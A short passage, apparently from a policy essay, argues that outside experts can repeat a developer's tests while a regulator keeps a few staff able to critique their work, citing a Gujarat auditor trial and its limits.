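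Outside experts can therefore do most of the work of repeating a developer's tests, and often the first round of criticism. The public body still needs a few staff who can criticise the experts' work, and it needs them before it signs the contract. The Gujarat trial measured how much it matters who chooses, pays and re-checks an auditor, but researchers designed the scheme with the regulator. The trial did not test whether a less knowledgeable regulator could have designed or run such a scheme alone.
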